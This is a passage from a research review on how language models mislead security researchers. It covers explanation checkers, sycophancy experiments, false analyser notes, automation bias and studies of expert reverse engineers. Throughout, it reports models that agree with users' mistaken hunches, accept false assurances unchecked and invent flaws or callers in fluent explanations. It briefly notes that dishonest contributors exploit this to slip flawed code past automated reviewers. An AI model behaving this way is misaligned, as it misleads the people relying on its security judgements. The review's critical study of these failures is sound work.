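Hu and colleagues also claim that, on the checks VERA runs with programs, it matches or beats a judge that uses a language model for every check. Their table contradicts this for scope errors and incomplete traces. With Mistral Large, the model-only judge caught 94–100% of both, well above VERA's results, with almost no false alarms. The text gives VERA's rate for incomplete traces as 91.5%, but none of VERA's figures for them in the table is above 71%. The Mistral judge raised more false alarms in other checks, up to 26% for invented paths, so it wasn't better overall.

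### What VERA found in real explanations

Hu and colleagues ran VERA on the records of six models and found errors about as often in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. Wrong state changes appeared in 39% of both groups, and inconsistent verdicts appeared in 64% of the correct group and 59% of the incorrect group. They conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons.

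Another possible explanation is that VERA mostly detects careless record-keeping, which would also make its flags unrelated to whether the verdict is correct. A model may analyze a function correctly and still omit a step from a long form. Some of the flagged errors are clearly substantive, though. For `disk_seqf_stop`, Sonnet 5 recorded a pointer as null, used it in the next step and then stated that the code had no null-pointer flaw.

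VERA also flags too many records to work as a simple filter. Hu and colleagues compared it with judges that read free-form explanations, and their agreement figures imply that VERA found an error in more than 90% of cases. Its flagging of 98% of the safe functions that all six models had called vulnerable is therefore less impressive. An analyst can use the flags to choose which claim to examine, but a flag alone is a poor reason to discard a report.

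The paper's claim that VERA exposes 87% of the errors that a free-form judge misses needs similar care. Hu and colleagues found that the judge reported no error in 86.8% of the cases VERA had flagged. Counting all of these as missed errors assumes that every VERA flag is correct. The paper's agreement figures also suggest a lower miss rate, between 59% and 78% depending on the judge model, though the 86.8% figure may count individual errors instead of whole records.

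Hu and colleagues acknowledge that VERA covers only five types of memory and resource flaws in C and C++ and can't follow a pointer through code it hasn't received. VERA also has less to check when a model writes a sparse record, which can make weak reasoning look sound. One of the six models, Nemotron 3 Nano, failed to produce a usable record about a quarter of the time.

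## Models that agree with the researcher or with a tool

A false explanation can start in the prompt. If a researcher includes a mistaken suspicion or a wrong note from an analysis tool, the model may produce a fluent argument for it. This tendency to agree with the view in the prompt is called sycophancy. It matters in vulnerability research because people rarely ask about a piece of code without already suspecting something.

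### Sycophancy and ignorance

A model that wrongly agrees with a researcher may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Its agreement is sycophantic only if it can answer correctly but agrees anyway. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by first asking each question neutrally and keeping only those that the model answers correctly. If a model answers that 18 − 12 is 6 but then agrees with a user who claims it is 5, a lack of knowledge can't explain the error.

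This test is harder to apply to code, because a researcher's remark may contain real information. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a model may be updating rationally when it changes its answer after such a remark. Suppose a model is given only `copy_label` and reports an overflow, then withdraws the report when the researcher wrongly writes that every caller checks the length. The withdrawal is reasonable given the information the model had. *Pander Score* (2026) defines the sycophantic case more narrowly, as support for a claim that follows the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence the user supplied. A model that withdrew the report because the researcher wrote "I'm fairly sure this is fine" would probably meet that definition.

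A model's lack of flattery does not show that it judges claims independently. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and praise correspond to separate patterns in a model's internal activity. They could strengthen or weaken each pattern with little effect on the others. This suggests that a model trained to stop praising its users may accept their mistakes as readily as before, though the main tests used arithmetic and simple facts.

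### How a hunch becomes its own evidence

A model's explanation of a suspected bug is no evidence that the bug exists if the model would have written a similar explanation for safe code. Suppose a researcher suspects that a cleanup routine frees a buffer twice and asks a model to explain the double free. The model names the functions, lists the calls in order and describes the damage. The researcher now has a detailed account that matches the hunch and feels like a second opinion.

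If a model agrees whether or not a flaw is real, a researcher who treats its agreement as evidence becomes more overconfident with each supportive answer. For example, a researcher who starts at 50% and assumes that a supportive answer is twice as likely when the flaw is real would reach 67% after one such answer and 89% after three. The estimate should still be 50%.

Even a user who reasons perfectly can fall into this trap, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically. After n answers, d₁ to dₙ, the user's belief in a hypothesis h is proportional to

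p(h) × p(d₁ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h).

If the answers reflect the world, this product comes to favour the hypothesis that best fits the truth, but if the model picks answers to fit the user's guess, it comes to favour that guess, whether or not it is true. The user's only mistake is assuming that the answers don't depend on the guess.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 online participants, who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their guess and received a new example. The first example was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" and then receives 8-10-12 learns nothing about whether the guess is right, because that example fits both rules.

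With the unmodified chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. With random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The unmodified chatbot produced similar results to one instructed to confirm every guess.

The chatbot misled people with valid examples of the rule. A model can similarly support a wrong claim about code by describing `handle_request` accurately and never mentioning `restore_backup`. But the puzzle took about five minutes and had no stakes, so it doesn't show how far security experts would follow a model. Experts can also run the code, which behaves the same whatever they suspect.

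### Why asking again adds little

If the researcher asks "are you sure?" in the same chat, the hunch is still in the conversation, and the question itself hints at a preferred answer. Batista and Griffiths cite an earlier study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed. A model may therefore be wrong whether it changes its answer or keeps it.

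Asking the same question in a new chat reveals an error only if the model's answer changes. This would have helped with Sistla and colleagues' agent, which gave different answers about the same string loop, but not with Qwen3-8B, which called Bayer and colleagues' array loop safe every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such errors self-consistent, and its test for them is whether the model gives the same wrong answer in 15 further samples. Repeating the prompt also repeats any hunch the researcher put in it, which can sway each new answer.

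A different model gives a better second opinion, but not an independent one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The correlation was higher among more accurate models, so agreement between two of the best systems is weaker evidence than their individual accuracy suggests. These findings come mainly from multiple-choice questions.

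A researcher can learn more by opening two new chats and asking one for the best argument that the code is flawed and the other for the best argument that it is safe. If both sound convincing, the researcher can't use fluency to choose between them, but can look for a specific fact about the code on which they disagree.

### Wording and earlier verdicts

A prompt can influence a model's verdict without stating anyone's opinion. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same functions with different introductions, each in a reassuring and an alarming version. Their C and C++ set contained 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts. The table shows the change in the share of functions flagged, in percentage points, from the reassuring version to the alarming one, first for vulnerable functions and then for harmless ones.

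| Reassuring and alarming versions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT 5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines, or identify potential violations | +17 / +23 | +11 / +14 | +6 / +8 |
| Stakes: false alarms cause delays, or missed flaws cause breaches | +14 / +19 | +21 / +22 | +20 / +21 |
| Earlier automated analysis: marked "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" | +28 / +32 | −9 / −11 | +4 / +5 |
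| Author: a principal security engineer or a new junior developer | −1 / −2 | −4 / −6 | +4 / +3 |

In nearly every cell, false alarms changed about as much as correct detections. Across all eight models, 49% to 55% of "vulnerable" verdicts were right, roughly what guessing would achieve. The wording changed how readily the models called code vulnerable but hardly changed how well they told vulnerable code from safe code.

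Models also sometimes made extra detections without finding the flaw. GPT 5.2 judged nine vulnerable functions safe with a neutral prompt but vulnerable after reading that a principal security engineer had written them. It identified the flaw in only two. In one of the nine, duplicate names in the input could fail an assertion and crash the program, but the model reported a dangling pointer that didn't exist.

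Asking for violations raised detection by 16 points on average over a neutral prompt, while asking whether the code follows the guidelines lowered it by only 3.5. When the prompt described the stakes, a sentence about avoiding delays from false alarms lowered detection by 25 points, but a warning about breaches barely changed it. A researcher who is tired of low-quality reports and tells a model not to waste maintainers' time may therefore be suppressing real findings.

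An earlier verdict shifted models' judgements by an average of 17 points on flaws that require following a program's state, such as use-after-free, and by 10 points on flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as an out-of-bounds write. This is unfortunate because researchers most need help with the first kind.

Shahriar and colleagues don't describe these effects as sycophancy, since none of the prompts stated what the user believed. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested leading prompts on code smells, which are signs of poor design. Models changed their judgement of identical code in up to 72% of cases. Poor design is partly a matter of taste, so models may change their judgement less often on a question with a definite answer. Other research shows that dishonest contributors can exploit this sensitivity to context to get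 flawed code past automated reviewers.

### True and false notes from an analysis tool

An earlier verdict such as "marked SAFE" gives a model nothing to check. Notes about particular lines do, and Liu and Gao built their main experiment in *Trusting the Tool* around them. They wrote an analyser that lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function. For each operation, it notes which conditions always hold there and what the function fails to guarantee. They then asked models to judge functions under six conditions:

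- no notes;
- all the true notes;
- only the true notes about operations that the security fix touched;
- only true notes about other operations;
- false assurances, which told the model that a vulnerable function had the check it was missing;
- false alarms, which told the model that a fixed function lacked a check it had.

In one pair from GPAC, for example, the fixed version rejects an index, `pps_id`, if it is negative or above 255. The false assurance for the vulnerable version was that the function checked `pps_id >= 0` on line 12. That line contained only `return -1;`, so a model could refute the assurance by reading the line.

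The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits. The main comparisons used 187 of the pairs, and the rest were used mostly to test remedies. True notes helped little. Giving two DeepSeek configurations every true note raised accuracy by about two points, which is within the margin of error. Limiting the notes to the relevant operations raised it by four to six points, which was also not significant.

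To measure the harm from false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations. These are the results for the first four configurations:

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected: true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
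| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with true notes. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was measured on 29 functions and isn't significant. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they sometimes raised it.

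The written answers suggest that this happens because models told that a check is missing tend to look for it and find it, while models told that a check exists tend to repeat the claim and move on. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognize a false assurance but had not checked without being asked.

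Part of the gap may exist because assurances are harder to refute than alarms. The model can refute an alarm by finding one check, but to refute an assurance it must establish that no check exists. In 57 pairs of fixed and vulnerable functions, it refuted every false claim for 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

The comparison may also overstate the harm. The true notes about a vulnerable function included a correct warning, which the false assurance replaced, so some of deepseek-chat's 11-point drop may come from losing a useful hint. True notes about the relevant operations had improved its detection by about six points over no notes, though that gain was not significant.

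### The replication

Accuracy alone is misleading here, because a model that already calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move further in that direction. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note shifted verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes. They then subtracted the shift for false alarms from the shift for false assurances, so the result is zero if models follow both equally and positive if they follow assurances more.

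They devised this measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction before running the other seven, and it held. On average, false assurances moved the new models 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive for every new model except kimi-k2.6, which called 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes.

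This qualifies the finding of Shahriar and colleagues. If false notes only made models more or less willing to call code vulnerable, notes that call code safe and notes that call it vulnerable should shift verdicts by similar amounts. When the model can check a note's claim, the direction of the claim also seems to matter.

### Getting a model to check the notes

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The best instruction within the audit prompt treated each assurance as a claim still to verify. It raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. When they repeated the test on 192 new pairs, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant. Printing the cited source line beside each note had no effect, even where the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

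Checking the notes in a separate call before the audit worked better. The first call receives the function and the notes, marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it. The audit then receives the confirmed notes, the unclear ones with a label, and a list of the refuted claims. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% without lowering its accuracy on true notes. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by five points with true notes, but neither change was significant.

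Listing the refuted claims seems to matter, because silently removing them gained only six points in development tests. But the check can also reject true warnings. When Liu and Gao ran it on deepseek-chat's true notes, it refuted 45% of the real concerns but 2% of the real assurances. Users of such a check should read the line it quotes before discarding a warning.

The study is a preprint, and Liu and Gao registered their prediction internally, publishing it only after collecting the data. The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, so the results may not carry over to systems from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Most ran without extended reasoning. The size of the effect varied between samples. False assurances seemed not to affect qwen-plus at first, but they lowered its detection by 11 points on the 300 later pairs. Each model judged one function at a time, and an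 analyser's real mistakes may be harder to refute than the invented ones.

A researcher who writes "the caller holds the lock" is giving the same kind of assurance as the tool's notes. The experiment does not show that models treat the two alike, but the prudent course is to assume they do and ask about the lock in a separate chat that includes the callers' code.

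## Anchoring, automation bias and the limits of expertise

A model's false answer, including one prompted by a researcher's own mistaken premise, can mislead the researcher. Psychologists studied this kind of problem long before language models existed, both in general work on judgement and in studies of people using automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. Their terms for it overlap, but a single false claim can illustrate the differences.

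### One false claim in three situations

In the device program, `handle_request` rejects long labels before they reach `copy_label`, but `restore_backup` doesn't. The claim that `copy_label` is safe because its callers validate the length is therefore false.

A researcher who reads an AI tool's claim about code before opening the source may anchor on it, meaning that her own judgment stays too close to the first answer she saw. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, identified adjustment from an anchor as one of three rules of thumb that usually work but cause predictable errors. In one of their experiments, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

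A model's answer is evidence, unlike the random number in the classic anchoring experiment, so a researcher should adjust her estimate somewhat. Going by Hu and colleagues' audit, a "safe" verdict from Claude Sonnet 5 should lower a 50% estimate of the chance of a flaw to about 40%. If she lowers it to 10%, she has given the verdict far too much weight and will read the code expecting to find no flaw.

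She then opens `handle_request`, finds the length check and stops looking. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. The check exists, but she would have found the flaw only by looking for a caller that lacks such a check.

In the second situation, she has read all the callers and noted that `restore_backup` checks nothing. The model then tells her that callers validate the length, and she deletes her note. Anchoring explains little because she had made her own judgement first. She followed a machine's wrong advice despite evidence she already had, which is an error of commission.

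In the third case, the model scans the program and reports two genuine flaws elsewhere but doesn't mention `copy_label`. She confirms those two and moves on. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission. Liu and Gao, summarising research on automated aids, count both kinds of error as automation bias.

Complacency means paying too little attention to a machine that usually works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues divide the terms differently in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking automation bias to wrong advice and treating missing advice as a separate problem.

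Reading the code before asking the model would prevent anchoring in the first situation. It would help in the second only if she trusted her notes, and in the third only if she had read `copy_label` and its callers without a finding to prompt her.

### Too much reliance and too little

These errors do not justify ignoring machines. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Liu and Gao note that false alarms often cause disuse, and that appropriate reliance requires trust that matches the aid's actual reliability.

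*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of a machine's wrong answers that people accept. Underreliance is the failure to accept a right answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about some code and 90 are right. A researcher who accepts everything has an overreliance of 100%, because she accepts all ten wrong answers. If she rejects 30 answers at random, she should reject about three wrong ones, so her overreliance falls to about 70%. But she also rejects about 27 right answers and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A fall in overreliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the right answers people rejected.

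### Why experts might be safe

Many security researchers would say that these findings matter less for them because they can check what a model tells them. The argument has four premises:

1. Experts could recognise the error.
2. They will look for it.
3. Checking the answer costs less than doing the work without the model.
4. The errors resemble those that experts have learned to spot.

The first premise holds best for misread code. An experienced C programmer who considers an `index` of −1 will see that `index < len` doesn't protect the buffer. Invented guarantees are harder to catch, since even an expert may not know which code must free memory after a failed call to an unfamiliar library. A false claim that no attacker can reach a flaw may contain no visible error, because it omits the caller that makes it false.

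Experts may also fail to recognise an error in a case they would have judged correctly alone. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI help, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both.

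Participants performed 53–67% better than without help when the predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Good performance meant more concern for patients with emergencies and less for those without, so a drop of more than 100% presumably means that participants were more worried about patients without emergencies than about those with them. Some of the misleading predictions were about routine cases, which participants handled easily without AI.

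Morey and colleagues conclude that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They argue that the predictions changed how participants thought about the patients, and that neither low effort nor a conscious decision to defer to the machine explains the result. Adding the notes on relevant data to the predictions made no significant difference, and the notes alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions but weaker.

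This evidence is limited. About 97% of the participants were students, so the experiment provides little evidence about experienced nurses, although Morey and colleagues also write that years of experience don't reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes. The largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, not from typical errors. Security researchers can also run the program, whereas the participants could only study records. Still, the result is a problem for the first premise, because participants who were able to judge a case correctly didn't always do so after seeing a wrong prediction.

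### Whether experts will look

Experts who could recognise an error still need a reason to look for it. An explanation that wrongly describes a function as safe gives them no such reason, and they have many other functions to read.

According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, people are less likely to question automation that they believe is right at least 70% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview's confirmation rate is 90.6%. If errors are independent, a researcher who checks ten of its findings has about a 37% chance of seeing no errors. She might reasonably conclude that the tool is good, but she might also stop checking, and about one in eleven findings would still be false.

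Even experts can read too much into a small sample. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which experienced research psychologists did this and greatly overestimated how often the results would replicate. Those psychologists used statistics in their work, which most security researchers don't do.

An answer's wording may not prompt the reader to check it either. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. The models held back from causal claims in 91.7–100% of cases when asked to examine the data as academics, but in only 6.7–18.3% when asked for practical advice. A short request to reconsider the causal question restored this caution in 71.4–100% of the cases. If models treat code in the same way, which Okumura didn't test,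 someone who asks "what should I fix?" will get fewer caveats than someone who asks whether the evidence shows a flaw.

Incentives also matter. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly with an AI's help, and the higher payment reduced overreliance. Security researchers have much more at stake, but mostly when they report something. A false report can damage a researcher's reputation, but she usually notices no consequences from wrongly dismissing a flaw. A bug bounty, which pays for confirmed flaws, therefore encourages her to check the model's claims that code is vulnerable much more than its claims that code is safe.

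### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Of the premises, Vasconcelos and colleagues most directly tested the third, that checking takes less effort than doing the work. They attribute overreliance to people weighing the effort of checking against what they would gain. If checking takes about as much effort as the task itself, many just accept the answer. An explanation should therefore help only if it makes checking much easier.

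They tested this by asking online participants to choose the correct exit from a maze with four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit that was correct 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in the small (10 by 10) and medium (25 by 25) mazes. It reduced overreliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50), where tracing a marked path is much easier than solving the maze. In a second study, other participants received the path as a list of steps, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who received no explanation, since matching a long list of steps to a maze is tedious.

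The third study made mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that overreliance isn't inevitable and that people reject errors they can easily see.

Most explanations of code are closer to the list of steps. A paragraph about `evict_entry` may describe five operations, and the reader has to find each one in the source and check the order. A line number, a quoted condition or an input value makes this easier, as the highlighting did. For example, if an explanation includes the general claim that `limit_count` never returns more than `MAX_ITEMS`, a reader can prompt the model for the result for each value of `strict` and check the two cases in seconds.

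Highlighting worked because the wrong path visibly crossed a wall, but many false explanations of code contain no such visible error. If a model omits `restore_backup`, the path it describes through `handle_request` is still correct at every step. Checking that path takes little effort but doesn't reveal the omission, and finding the missing caller requires searching the program. The third premise is often false for this kind of claim, and a clear explanation can hide that by making the easy part of the check seem like the whole check.

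The maze participants were also not experts, and every maze contained all the information they needed. A researcher with one function and an explanation of its callers doesn't have all the information they need.

### Explanations that people cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily verify an answer. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which are too hard for most people with that education. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered wrongly, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

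| What participants saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% | not applicable |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| The full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| An argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 72.4% |

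Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Their figures support this only weakly. Both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, but the full reasoning didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers, and the one-sided argument increased it by only four points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of four or even seven points could easily be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

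The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%. It was between 40.9% and 43.9% for the other four groups. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to those participants' limited knowledge, which is plausible, but all the groups had similar backgrounds.

Participants rated the one-sided arguments as the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, but a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they couldn't have shown this. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. These subgroups are small, and according to the paper, most of the answers whose reasoning participants found unhelpful were wrong. Even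 so, an expert who finds an explanation of a locking rule satisfying shouldn't treat that feeling as a check on whether it is correct.

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, which is some support for asking a model to argue both sides. But among people who claimed to know the answer immediately, those given no explanation did best. They judged 80.0% of answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. The two groups were probably too small to show that the arguments did harm.

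### Errors that look like good work

The fourth premise is that experts know what mistakes look like. They have usually learned this from human colleagues and older analysis tools, whose errors often have visible signs. A colleague who hasn't read a function's callers will tend to say so or become vague when pressed, but a model can describe callers it was never given in the same tone and detail as code it was given.

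Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests why this is persuasive. People often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical example. In one experiment, participants read personality descriptions of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. One description, of a man called Dick, was written to say nothing about his profession. Participants put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whether the group contained 70 engineers or 30. When they had no description, they correctly put the chance that someone from the group was an engineer at 70% or 30%.

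A polished vulnerability report can have the same effect. Before reading a report in 2025, a curl maintainer should have given it about a 5% chance of being genuine. A severity rating and a neat list of steps are little evidence that the flaw exists if false reports include them just as often. But they make the report look like a good one, so the maintainer can easily forget the 5%. The invented HTTP/3 report probably fooled Stenberg at first for a similar reason.

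Tversky and Kahneman also found that people feel more confident when the evidence is consistent, even if its parts repeat one another. They call this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity, and note that it persists in people who know why their predictions are unreliable. Suppose an explanation says that the length is validated, that the copy therefore stays within bounds and that `is_admin` can't change. The second and third claims depend entirely on the first, although the three look like separate reassuring facts. If the first has a 70% chance of being true, the whole explanation is at most 70% likely to be true.

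Experts can learn what models' errors look like, but the errors change, and invented functions are no longer the warning sign they were in 2025. Models may also fail where an expert wouldn't think to look, as the algorithm did on cases that nurses found easy. A researcher who watches a model work out a difficult use-after-free will naturally trust it to read a simple length check, but that success is limited evidence that the model will read the check correctly.

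### The case for trusting experts

Experts do reject much bad output, as the curl team did with most of the Mythos report. PSQH cites research in which people confident in their own decisions were less prone to automation bias, and the participants who knew the exam answers did well without any explanation. An expert in a particular codebase is in a similar position, and is likely harder to mislead than someone who doesn't know the subject.

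Refusing good advice is also harmful. Someone who dismissed every Mythos Preview finding that the independent firms assessed would have avoided about 165 unconfirmed ones but left nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws unfixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in an earlier study, where methods for making people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones.

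This reply succeeds against the view that experts should distrust models in general, but it doesn't show that experts are safe. Most of the bad output that experts are known to have rejected consists of false alarms, so an expert's long record of spotting bad reports is little evidence of how often she wrongly moved on from a vulnerable function. Confidence also protects people only on subjects where they have earned it. An expert on memory errors may feel just as sure about a locking rule in a part of the kernel she has never read.

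## Experiments on experts who work with language models

Most experiments on overreliance have tested students or online volunteers on tasks far from software. Few have compared experienced people doing familiar work with and without a model, which is needed to learn whether expertise protects against overreliance. Basque and colleagues ran the experiment closest to vulnerability research, as a follow-up to their survey of reverse engineers.

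### Two programs, one with a model and one without

The 48 participants had all answered the survey, and most were recruited through personal and professional contacts. Half described themselves as experts, with an average of six years of experience, and half as novices, with an average of two.

Each participant analysed two compiled programs, one with a model's help and one without, with the help randomly assigned to one of the two. One program was a server that accepts remote commands, and the other was an encrypted file manager with several user accounts. Each had 26 functions, fewer than 500 lines of source code and deliberate weaknesses. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could read a secret text that each program protected.

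Participants worked in the decompiler IDA Pro, with a plugin that could summarise a function, suggest names, recognise standard algorithms, describe library functions and search a function for vulnerabilities. They could also chat with the model. Most of the available models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from 2024. Participants had no debugger and were not allowed to run the programs. The researchers excluded one person who did. Together, the other 48 worked for 109 hours and queried the models 1,517 times.

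Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, giving one point for each of seven facts about the program and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the points. The understanding rate was the score divided by the minutes spent. As the paper describes it, the scoring did not deduct points for false statements, so a participant who reported an invented flaw could still score well. It also favoured the models' strengths, because five of the 14 facts were names of standard algorithms.

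### Novices caught up with experts

Novices' average understanding rate rose from 0.04 points per minute without a model to 0.07 with one, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. With a model, they no longer differed significantly from experts. Experts' rate rose slightly, but not significantly.

Basque and colleagues' data are too limited to support their conclusion that using a model does not affect experts' understanding rate. With only 24 experts, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The statistical tests also treated the aided and unaided sessions as if they came from different people, which probably made a small effect harder to find.

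The experts seem to have been more skilled than the novices. The paper reports that experts averaged 4.79 and novices 3.12 in sessions without a model. But these figures match the averages over all sessions in the paper's table, so they probably include sessions with a model. If so, they understate the gap in unaided skill, since novices gained more from the model.

People who often used language models for reverse engineering asked fewer questions, about 20 per program compared with 35, but they didn't understand the programs measurably better or faster.

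### Standard algorithms and custom code

Experts' viewing time differed significantly between aided and unaided sessions for six functions. Four of these implemented standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, and experts with a model worked through them more than twice as fast. The exact speedup is unclear because the abstract gives "up to 2.4×" and the results section gives at least 248%.

The other two functions contained custom logic. Experts with a model were at least 314% slower on these, taking three to four times as long. They also returned to one of them, a request handler, up to 14 times more often.

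The model may have misled experts about the custom code, or experts may have saved time on standard algorithms and spent it on the parts that needed thought. Basque and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fits the finding that experts' overall understanding rate didn't fall. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, because small studies tend to exaggerate the differences that pass a significance test.

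There is better evidence that the models described custom code less reliably. For 13 functions that implemented standard algorithms, 85% of the models' suggested names matched the function's purpose, compared with 66% of the names people chose. The paper calls this difference significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, presumably a typo for 0.04. For 37 other functions, 57% of the models' names and 65% of people's names matched, a difference that was not significant. About 43% of the models' names for these functions were wrong or too far from the truth to count as matches.

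Experts' sessions produced an average of 84 names, comments and type definitions with a model and 54 without one. Participants who wrote more of these by hand understood the program better, but having more written by the model was not associated with better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function makes an analyst commit to a theory of what it does, and that accepting a suggested name skips this step. Alternatively, people who already understand a program may find more things to name.

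### An overflow that did not exist

Twenty of the 96 explanations contained at least one false statement, ten from the 48 sessions with a model and ten from the 48 without. With samples this small, the true rates could still differ by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

Three of the false statements described something that didn't exist, and all three came from participants who had used a model. Each had asked it to look for vulnerabilities in the server program, and it had suggested a buffer overflow, in a different function for each participant. They each spent at least 231% more time than average on the suggested function and then reported the overflow in their explanation.

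With only three cases, all of them would have fallen in the aided sessions about 12% of the time even if using a model had no effect on how often write-ups included invented flaws. The evidence is stronger than that count suggests, though, because the researchers could trace each invented overflow to the model's answer. Participants used the vulnerability search only 34 times, so about one use in eleven led to an invented flaw in a final write-up.

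People who used the vulnerability search more often tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. This doesn't show that the search caused the low scores, because participants who are struggling are more likely to ask a model to find the flaw and would probably have scored badly anyway.

The ban on debuggers probably made the harm worse. A researcher who suspects an overflow would normally test the idea by sending the program an overlong input, and might drop it within minutes. These participants could only keep reading. However, researchers often have to judge code they can't easily run, such as firmware for a device they don't own.

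### Were the three participants experts?

Basque and colleagues do not say whether the three people who reported the overflow were experts. They write in the introduction that hallucinations harmed experts "in some cases", mainly when the experts were identifying vulnerabilities, but they give no count by level of expertise.

A post by EURECOM, a French research institute where one of the researchers works, makes the stronger claim that experts "frequently followed the lead" when a model suggested a vulnerability that didn't exist, and were among the most affected. The published numbers don't establish this. At most three experts can have reported an invented flaw, although others may have pursued one and dropped it before writing their explanation.

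The post also claims that the models caused false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions. The closest figure in the paper is that 20 of the 96 explanations contained at least one false statement, and people working without a model wrote half of those 20.

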